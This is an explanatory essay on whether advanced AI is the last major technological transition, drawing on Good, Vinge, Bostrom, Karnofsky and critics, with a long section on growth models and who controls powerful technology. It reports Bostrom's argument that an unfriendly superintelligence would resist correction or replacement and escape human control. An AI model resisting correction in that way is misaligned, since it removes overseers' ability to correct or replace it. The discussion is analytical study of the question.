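# The claim that advanced AI is the last major technological transition, and what it implies for who controls powerful technology

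## What the claim says and where it comes from

Several writers on the long-run future hold that advanced AI will be the last major technological transition, meaning the last change in human life on the scale of farming or industry. By advanced AI they mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including scientific and technical research. They expect change to accelerate afterwards. If they are right, whoever controls AI when it arrives may keep that control, because no later transition will displace them. A separate argument about who those people will be is that, in business history, new technologies have always enriched a few founders of much the same kind, and that AI should do so again.

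The reasoning breaks into four claims.

- Finality: advanced AI is the last major transition.
- Acceleration: change after it is hyperbolic, with growth rates that themselves keep rising.
- Control: who controls the technology at that moment therefore matters more than it did in earlier transitions.
- Precedent: technology wealth has always gone to a few similar founders, so it will again.

No standard text joins all four. They have different authors, and plenty of people accept one while rejecting another.

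### How the four claims depend on each other

The claim that AI is the last major transition is separate from the claim that it will speed up growth. AI could be the last transition even if the world economy kept growing at a steady few percent a year, and if growth did speed up after AI, a further technology could speed it up again. Acceleration could still make AI the last transition, because if growth were fast enough, everything the laws of physics allow would soon be invented, leaving no new technology to cause another one.

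The control claim depends on AI being the last major transition and on growth accelerating. If another transition lay ahead, the winners of this one could lose their position in it, much as landowners gave way to factory owners. If growth stayed slow, rivals would have time to catch up. The claim also requires that a lead in AI turn into power over other people, and that this power last. The usual term for the end state is lock-in, in which nobody can in practice change the distribution of power or values. Finally, the claim assumes that some human controls the AI.

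The argument from precedent doesn't depend on any of this. It is a generalisation about business history that someone with no opinion on AI could test. By itself, it predicts another group of very rich founders. Combined with the control claim, it implies that a small and unrepresentative group would hold power permanently. But the two are in tension, because finality and acceleration set AI apart from the steam engine and the computer, while the argument from precedent relies on AI's rewards going to the same kinds of people. The more AI differs from earlier technologies, the weaker the evidence their founders provide about AI's founders.

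A founder's wealth can also differ from their control over a company. Their wealth depends on value capture, the part of an innovation's total benefit that its inventors, founders or investors keep. Their control depends on control rights, the legal powers to appoint directors and make decisions for the company, which may not match their ownership share. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers, measures the income of owners as a class. It could rise steeply if machines took over most work, regardless of who founded the companies that made them.

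### Major transitions and two kinds of growth

A major transition is a change in how people produce things that is large enough to alter the long-run growth rate. Such changes are rare. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, the technology writer Jason Crawford counts only three basic modes of production in human history, those of the stone age, the agricultural age and the industrial age. Electric power is not on his list. It enabled many other improvements within industrial production but did not replace it.

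The economy grew at a different rate in each era. According to Crawford, world output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts growth after farming began at a tenth of a percent a year. An economy growing at that rate takes about seven centuries to double, compared with thirty-five years at two percent. Crawford reasons that if the pattern continued, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and the world economy would double every seven years or sooner. He thinks AI is the best candidate for a technology that could do this.

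An economy that jumps to a higher constant growth rate is still growing exponentially, not hyperbolically. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, whether two percent or thirty, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took twenty years, the next ten, the next five, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within forty years. No real economy can do that, so anyone who predicts hyperbolic growth must mean growth up to some limit. Crawford puts the limit at the best technology physics allows. He writes that acceleration stops there, though the economy can keep growing at a constant rate for as long as it can accumulate capital.

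Growth could accelerate through a feedback loop, a process whose output increases its own inputs, as when better technology supports more researchers. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, uses robots to distinguish fast growth from accelerating growth. Robots that build more robots would make output grow much faster than today, but still exponentially. If robots and AI systems also invented better technology, the growth rate itself would rise. The acceleration claim therefore depends on the automation of research, because cheap machine labour alone would not establish it.

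### Vinge, Kurzweil and Karnofsky

The idea is much older than today's AI systems. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds faster than human ones, he reasoned, would bring an equally large change and could build still more intelligent minds on an even shorter time scale.

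Vinge built on I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, but he thought Good had overlooked the worst consequences. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. On this view, owning the machine would not mean controlling it. Vinge thought people could choose the initial conditions, but he doubted that they could choose not to build it. Every advance in automation gives such an advantage, he argued, that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also described how his prediction could fail. Computer hardware would stop improving early in the 21st century because nobody could automate the design work it required, and the runaway growth in machine intelligence would never begin.

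The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, turned the forecast into a general law. *What's Your Law?* (Kurzweil, 2004), his short version, treats technology as a continuation of evolution, in which each stage uses the products of the last and so goes faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates. He expects AI that can do everything a human being can by 2029, and the "Singularity" by 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Vinge and Kurzweil both describe what they expect as exponential, but an exponential curve has no such point, unlike a hyperbolic one. Kurzweil's law also extrapolates a pattern across very different things, from biological evolution to computing, and the pattern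 alone gives no reason why the next stage must follow it.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supplied an economic mechanism. The summary on his blog Cold Takes, *The "most important century" blog post series*, begins with a loop that he thinks drove most of economic history: more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into larger populations. AI that could automate science and technology, which Karnofsky calls PASTA, would restore the loop, with extra AI systems in place of extra people. Under standard growth models, productivity would then go to infinity within this century. Karnofsky does not take the infinity literally, and points out that the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain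 even today's growth rate for another ten thousand years.

In a companion post, Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Karnofsky also asks what would remain of his thesis without lock-in. He grants that billions of years of unpredictable developments might follow, but says this would still be "our last chance to shape the transition" from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. In this sense, AI is the last transition that humans steer, which is a weaker claim than that nothing comparable will ever happen again. It gives people a reason to care who is in charge at the time, without implying that those people will stay in charge.

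He claims little originality and lists Dario Amodei among the people who shaped his thinking. Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company whose power the idea concerns.

Some writing on AI links the speed of the transition to who ends up in control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the Oxford research institute Forethought, argues that decisions would have to be made far faster than human institutions can handle, and that some, such as agreements to share power, would have to come before any superintelligent adviser could help. (An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing improvement of AI by AI that does AI research.) 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a single company ends up with ten or a hundred times the intellectual capacity of today's entire scientific community, in a world that otherwise looks much the same. Both points would apply to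 any transition that moved fast enough, whether or not it was the last.

### Alexandr Wang's statement of November 2026

People at AI companies have since taken up the argument. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's conduct over the next year would have great consequences. People in the field usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task.

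A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, prompted the claim. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it two days earlier. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two bodies from the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release, while the institute that offers a million-dollar prize for the problem had not yet decided whether to pay.

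Wang concluded from the proof that AI models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research and improve themselves. He argued, in passages quoted at length in Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), that this research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". But experiments take time and equipment however clever the experimenter is, so they may well limit the speed of the whole process. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises a further doubt, that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The proof is strong evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but much weaker evidence for hyperbolic change across the economy.

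Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable. His worry is about people losing control to machines. He had already encountered the separate question of which people hold control when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. In a review of that paper, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI commentator Zvi called the imminent development of superintelligence an existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it.

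Elon Musk, whose own company builds AI, responded the same day with "Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns*. Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with the post's main point but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should step in. Fithian said the obvious alternative, an immediate halt to training new frontier models, would take power out of industry leaders' hands. In a follow-up, Wang pointed to Meta's safety work and to a proposal by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that all laboratories devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. *Meta AI chief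 makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) describes an August essay in which Zuckerberg had already objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". He proposes to deliver superintelligence to everyone, which would leave Meta among the companies that supply it.

### The main opponents

Opponents reject different parts of the claim. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein answered Wang that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who own the software, so she rejects finality and acceleration but shares the worry about control. Crawford, by contrast, expects acceleration but thinks cheap AI will let far more people start businesses and pursue their own projects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has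 speed limits, according to AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters who disagree with them. In an exchange of open letters with the blogger Scott Alexander, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that AI may not be so dangerous (Alexander, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, 2026). Many economists doubt that growth will be explosive. 80,000 Hours replies that most of them model AI as a tool that complements workers, and that models in which machines replace workers almost always produce explosive growth.

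Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sides with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments prove less than they suppose. He writes that those arguments show, at most, that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. A slow transition could still be the last one, so this kind of scepticism weakens the claim of acceleration, and the claim about control that depends on it, far more than the claim of finality.

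## Why advanced AI might be the last major transition

The claim that nothing comparable will follow AI goes back to one paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Parts of his argument were older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good wrote in 1959 that people could set a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. Later writers quote the 1965 version.

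### Good's argument

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

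The only thing to dispute in the definition is whether anyone will ever build such a machine. It is hard to deny that designing machines takes intellect. Human engineers designed the machine, and it far surpasses them at design, so it should be able to design a better one.

Good's premises establish only that the machine can make one improvement, not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he thought. Later improvements might be smaller. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep getting better forever, but the total improvement would never exceed twice the first. Whether real improvements shrink like this is an empirical question. It depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

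Good's conclusion doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If a machine already surpasses every human inventor, people no longer need to invent anything, even if the machine never builds a successor. But this holds only if such machines are cheap and plentiful enough to do all the inventing, which Good's definition doesn't address because it concerns ability.

People who quote the passage often leave out the condition at the end. A writer for Gizmodo calls the argument a "simple and elegant proof", but its conclusion holds only if somebody builds the machine and it turns out to be docile. The condition is also strange, because Good wanted the machine to tell people how to control it, and they could trust that advice only if they already knew the machine was docile. If the machine were not docile, people would still need at least one more invention, a means of controlling it. Or the machine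 might be their last invention because they had lost the power to invent anything else that mattered.

### Bostrom's restatement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) centers on that bleaker possibility. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book compares people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Human fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. People have the advantage of moving first, but Bostrom thinks they would get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. Good had mentioned docility only briefly, but Bostrom turned it into a research problem, the "control problem", and judged it difficult.

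Bostrom also described the explosion in more detail. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on the book's fourth chapter, describes a "crossover", the point at which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Human researchers largely set the pace until then, after which the AI does. In Bostrom's model, the AI then matches and later exceeds the abilities of all human civilisation. The notes add that the shape of his curve is probably an example, not a prediction. The crossover therefore clarifies what an explosion would involve but doesn't show that one would happen.

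Good and Bostrom mean different things by "last". Good means the last thing people need to invent, while Bostrom means the last chance to decide who or what is in charge. Writers who argue from economic growth often mean that AI will bring the last large increase in the growth rate, because growth will reach physical limits soon afterwards. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

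### The last invention people need to make

In remarks that Shah quotes in *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom calls AI the last invention in the sense of "a handing over of the baton". Inventing would continue, but machines would do it, perhaps far more than people ever did. Good's argument doesn't rule out one of their inventions changing the long-run growth rate again. Of the three meanings, Good's is the best supported but the least informative about later transitions.

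"Need" is also ambiguous. Humanity as a whole might not need to invent anything more, even though many people still needed to. Someone without access to the machine, or whose problems its owner ignored, would have to keep inventing.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison for AI. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines replace brain power too, it is unclear what work people would move to next. This is a good reason to think that AI could be the last transition in which human labour finds a new role, apart from work that customers want done by a human. The argument leaves open whether production would change again once machines ran it.

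### The last large speed-up

Growth cannot continue forever at today's rate, and the usual demonstration comes from Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*. At 2 percent a year, output would double about 234 times in 8,200 years, which gives

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the galaxy, which he puts at about 5 × 10⁶⁹. That is if anything too high, because he uses a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass and assumes that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest atom. Atoms beyond it would be out of reach, because even light would take far longer than 8,200 years to cross the galaxy. So each atom within reach would have to support about six times today's world output.

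The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar, earlier calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed that output doubles every fifteen years. Over ten thousand years, that would multiply output by 10²⁰⁰. Energy would limit growth sooner than the supply of atoms would. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, energy use growing at about 2 percent a year would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. If people used all that energy on Earth, the planet's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years.

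Economic value could grow without using more matter, because people could come to enjoy better music, or better lives, with the same number of atoms. Karnofsky answers this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, a person could live a whole year of such seconds, and every atom in the galaxy were a person living that year. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would pass this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, and correcting this brings the date forward by little more than a century.) After another 1,200 years, the economy would have to be 20 billion times more valuable still. He concedes that this isn't a mathematical proof, but it puts the burden on anyone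 who expects steady growth to last.

There is good reason to believe that growth at today's rate will end within ten thousand years or so, but that doesn't make AI the last speed-up before the end. The limit is equally compatible with all three possible futures Karnofsky describes, in which growth explodes, fades away, or is ended by a catastrophe. If growth faded, or if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, the Industrial Revolution would have been the last great speed-up.

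The limit also leaves a lot of room for growth. At 0.1 percent a year, ten thousand years of farming would have doubled world output about fourteen times, and 250 years of growth at 2 percent add about seven more doublings. The atoms in the galaxy would allow more than two hundred. Even if AI raised the growth rate and the economy doubled thirty times before growth leveled off, there would still be room for several more transitions before the economy reached the limit.

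To rule those out, one has to assume that AI-driven growth would reach the limit without stalling. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. At such speeds, a successor to AI would have little time to arrive. But this argument already assumes that AI will produce explosive growth. Physics gives people who doubt that assumption no independent reason to think AI will be the last speed-up.

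### The last moment at which control is open

Control of powerful technology could become permanent even if technology kept changing. A government that could suppress every dangerous invention, or a company that owned them all, might stay in charge through any number of further transitions. Control could also keep shifting after technology stopped changing. Karnofsky expects that if growth fades, people will be concerned with how to divide up the resources they have. No law of physics would make that division permanent.

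Bostrom expects a single decisive moment because he thinks a superintelligence with the wrong preferences would resist correction. If he is right, whoever built it would lose control along with everyone else, so his argument doesn't support the idea that the machine's owners would rule indefinitely. If the owners could control it, its resistance to correction would no longer make the outcome permanent, and rivals, laws or force might still remove them from power. Anyone who expects human owners to keep power needs a separate explanation of how they would do so.

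There may also be no single moment that settles who has control. Forethought expects AI that speeds up research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, bringing one hard decision after another. These include how to handle new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse, but a group that lost out in one could still influence the next, at least for a while. On this view, control would become fixed gradually, if at all, and the arrival of advanced AI would be the start of a dangerous period.

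### Transitions that AI itself would make

The most direct objection to calling advanced AI the last major transition is that a later transition made by AI would still count as one. If AI invented a way of producing things as different from today's industry as industry was from farming, AI would no longer be the last transition, even though machines had made the discovery.

Defenders can reply that such changes would come too fast to count separately. Bostrom has suggested that a superintelligence might quickly develop every technology that people can now foresee. If it did, a later historian could reasonably treat the whole period as one event. For anyone worried about power, the number of steps matters less than whether a later step could unseat whoever led at an earlier one. If a single owner's AI made all the breakthroughs, they could be treated as one step, but if several owners had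 AI of similar ability, a rival's breakthrough could overturn the leader within months.

A second difficulty comes from the historical pattern that leads many people to expect an AI transition. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* by describing how history at the largest scale seems to be a sequence of "growth modes", each much faster than the one before. Some people take this to suggest that a still faster one may be possible. If the pattern is evidence for a transition after industry, it is also evidence for one after AI.

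Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has the same problem, because it doesn't identify any technology as the last. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the law as a series of S-curves, in which each technology rises steeply and then levels off, and the next starts a steeper curve.

One could reply that AI is unlike farming and industry because it replaces the inventor. That may well be true, but then the case rests on Good's mechanism and no longer on the pattern of past transitions. Bostrom accepts this, writing that he does "not place much weight" on the sequence of growth modes.

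### Perez: a leap within an older revolution

The economist Carlota Perez denies that AI is a new technological revolution. In an article for Project Syndicate, she defines such a revolution as a cluster of closely related technologies, products and industries that can transform the whole economy, usually with some cheap input and a new infrastructure. She counts five since the 1770s: the original Industrial Revolution; steam and railways; steel, electricity and heavy engineering; oil, cars and mass production; and, since the 1970s, information and communications technology. She places AI in the last of these. It depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, and she thinks it may be the third big leap in the same revolution.

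She compares AI to plastics. In the 1930s synthetic materials spread into every industry from textiles to construction, displaced many skills and ruined countries that exported natural materials, but they were part of the mass-production revolution already under way. Electricity, she argues, likewise needed cheap steel for equipment and long-distance cables. She also allows that such a technology can be a forerunner of the next revolution, as early computers were in the 1950s. The next one might combine AI with biotechnology and new materials.

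If Perez is right, AI is neither a revolution of its own nor the last one, but her revolutions are smaller than major transitions. All five fall within Crawford's industrial age, so a sixth would not necessarily change the long-run growth rate as farming did. AI's dependence on earlier technology does not count against it either, since industry was a major transition even though it depended on farming to feed its workers.

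Perez's historical cases are also limited because technologies like plastics and electricity changed what people could make but could not do research. Her rule that no single technology can drive a long upsurge in development may hold for every technology so far and still fail for AI that does nearly all the work people do. Her account fits the AI of recent years better than the advanced AI that is claimed to be the last major transition. But it does give a reason to be wary of drawing conclusions about advanced AI from recent AI, because people living through a technological revolution have often been impressed by an advance within it.

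### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their view that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it to electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mainly argue that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI itself. Improving an AI system's design does not reform a regulator or reorganise a hospital. For example, they note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are plain.

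This bears on the weak step in Good's argument, where he moved from the ability to design better machines to an explosion, as if design were the only constraint. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems would remain. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make the related complaint that popular writers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across many kinds of task, as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

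Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect progress to stop at the advanced AI they describe, but they write "We do not know" about what comes next. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is a fair reason not to be confident about whether another major transition will follow AI, but it is not positive evidence that one will. The argument also depends on their rejection of a sudden take-off. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself.

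Nor would slow adoption make AI a lesser transition, since farming took thousands of years to spread and still changed how almost everyone lived.

### Inevitability and teleology

A more general objection is that people who predict the end of a historical sequence have often assumed that history was heading there. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, trace this assumption, known as teleology, through a century of predictions about technology. The American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil extends his own law back to the Big Bang and calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny".

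Fisher and Severini think more careful writers have inherited some of these ideas. Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and uses expert surveys to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but many of those experts probably held the ideas he was trying to avoid. In the more recent survey, only 31 percent of the people asked responded, and about 68 percent of those respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

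Sceptics make similar mistakes with different curves. Theodore Modis, a longtime critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. Adoption in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had said the forecast was only notional, but it shows how hard it is to locate a ceiling from the early part of a curve. Anyone who forecasts that AI will be the last speed-up has to locate one in the same way for technology as a whole.

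An idea's history does not show that it is false, though. Bostrom's surveys are about when AI will arrive, so their flaws do not affect his reasons for thinking that people would get only one chance. Good's argument is about what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and it does not require believing that history has a destination. The charge of teleology has more force against those who say that AI is bound to come and bound to be the last transition, since they need evidence for both claims and often offer only a trend.

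Fisher and Severini also warn that such beliefs can be partly self-fulfilling. Companies and states that think AGI is inevitable have a strong motive to reach it before their rivals, and their race brings it closer. The motive is stronger if they also believe AI is the last transition, because the losers would have no later transition in which to recover.

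## How growth becomes hyperbolic, and whether history shows it

The argument that AI will be the last great speed-up assumes that growth would then accelerate until it reached its limits. People who expect this often call such growth hyperbolic, which is a precise mathematical claim. Many also think growth has been hyperbolic before, because world output seems to have grown this way for most of the past twelve thousand years.

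### The growth equation

Call the world's yearly output Y. One equation covers exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and growth that slows down:

dY/dt = k·Y¹⁺ᵇ

The left side is the speed at which output rises, and k and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = k·Yᵇ

If b is zero, the growth rate is k whatever the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy grows, and growth is hyperbolic. If b is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy grows. When b is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. When b is ½, the economy has to quadruple for its growth rate to double.

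For any positive b, solving the equation gives

Y⁻ᵇ = k·b·(T − t)

where t is the present date and T is a fixed date in the future. As t approaches T, the right side shrinks to zero. The left side is 1 divided by Yᵇ, which can shrink to zero only if Y grows without limit. So output becomes infinite at T, after a finite wait. Combining this with the formula for the growth rate gives

growth rate = 1 / (b × time remaining)

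If b equals 1, an economy now growing at 2 percent a year has 1/0.02 = 50 years left before output becomes infinite in the model. Output is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the third 6.25. The growth rate doubles along with output, from 2 percent to 4, 8 and 16. After the third doubling, only 6.25 years are left, and all later doublings happen within that time.

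A smaller b delays the end but doesn't prevent it. With b at 0.55, one estimate for world history, the same economy reaches it after 91 years, and its first three doublings take about 29, 20 and 13 years.

Any real economy must stop following the hyperbolic curve before T, so the formula limits how long hyperbolic growth can last. The faster the economy is already growing, the shorter that limit is. At 30 percent a year, hyperbolic growth can last little more than three years if b is 1, and about six if b is 0.55. After AI arrives, growth could be hyperbolic for some years, but it would then have to settle at a constant rate, slow down or collapse.

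A forecast of hyperbolic growth is therefore incomplete without a rough estimate of where the hyperbolic phase ends. Suppose again that b is 1 and growth starts at 2 percent. If the phase ended after two doublings of output, the economy would be growing at 8 percent a year, a rate China sustained for decades. If it ended after seven, the economy would be doubling about every three months. Growth would have been hyperbolic in both cases, but only the longer phase would bring anything like what Vinge and Kurzweil describe.

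### More people, more ideas

An economy's size affects its growth rate only if people interact. If two isolated islands each grow at 2 percent a year, their combined output also grows at 2 percent. The interaction that matters most here is copying ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a plough or a field. An invention made in one place can therefore raise output everywhere, and a larger population makes more inventions.

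David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses a toy economy to show how this leads to acceleration. Output equals the stock of ordinary inputs, such as workers and factories, multiplied by the level of technology. Both start at 1, so output is 1. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to raise each to 2, and output becomes 2 × 2 = 4. The second generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units to each instead of one. Both rise from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation.

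The economist Michael Kremer applied this reasoning to population in 1993. In his simplest model, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The model follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that living standards stay near subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. Population therefore rises in step with technology, and its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1.

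Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. His results for b included 1.03 and 1.22, according to Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The model's assumption that everyone is equally likely to invent something is crude, since a few places and periods, such as Song China and Renaissance Italy, produced far more than their share of inventions. But unlike a fitted curve, the model explains why growth should depend on size.

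### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's feedback loop works only if people have more children when output rises. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, says this stopped around 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. This was part of the demographic transition. One explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. The rest of the world followed later. Worldwide, women had almost five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s.

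Growth continued after the loop broke, but it stopped accelerating in the leading economies, where income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900. Davidson attributes this to ideas becoming harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so that keeping growth constant takes a growing number of researchers. While more output still led to more people, the number of potential inventors rose fast enough for growth to accelerate anyway, but since then it has risen only fast enough to keep growth steady.

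For the world as a whole, the break came later than 1880, because populations in poorer countries kept growing faster well into the twentieth century. Scott Alexander's blog essay *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. For most of history, the doubling time fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. Alexander dates the end of this pattern to 1960, which he calls the year the singularity "was cancelled".

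### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

That same year, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot published the best-known forecast of this kind. The hyperbola they fitted to about 2,000 years of population estimates described the past well, with b close to 1. From it they calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking about the date.

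On that curve, the 3 billion people alive in 1960 would have become 6 billion by 1993 and 12 billion by 2010. World population reached 6 billion in 1999 and is still far short of 12 billion. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, so growth had been slowing for 58 years by the predicted date.

Almost nothing in two thousand years of data suggested that the curve would stop fitting. It did because people changed how they responded to being richer, and the fitted formula didn't include that response. Extrapolating world output in the same way carries the same risk.

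### Roodman's model of world output

Output might still be accelerating even though population is not. Roodman tested this for Open Philanthropy, where Davidson also worked. In his main data series, annual output rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. His early population figures come from a 1978 compilation by McEvedy and Jones. He took incomes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates begin in the year 1, and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population.

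Roodman then added depreciation to the growth equation, because tools wear out and people forget skills. He also added a stream of random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects last because a smaller economy invents less. Starting from the same point in 10,000 BCE, the model can produce very different histories. In one simulated run, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

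He estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which it reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of sixteen years either side. The probability that it never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure holds only if the model is correct and stays correct, so it doesn't measure how likely an explosion is.

The curve fits most of the record closely, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The date is also fairly stable when Roodman changes the data. Adding estimates back to a million BCE moves it to 2060 if he uses figures for every year after 1950, or to 2041 if he uses only every tenth year. An alternative series by the economist Brad De Long, which stops in 2000, gives 2022, a date that has already passed.

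But the model fails in the two periods that matter most here. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of its simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of forecasts from earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Random deviations would not come in runs like this.

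The growth formula gives a rough estimate of the recent shortfall. Leaving out the random shocks, a hyperbola with b at 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output grew at a little under 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. A hyperbola with the same b growing at that rate in 2019 would take about fifty years to become infinite, rather than twenty-eight.

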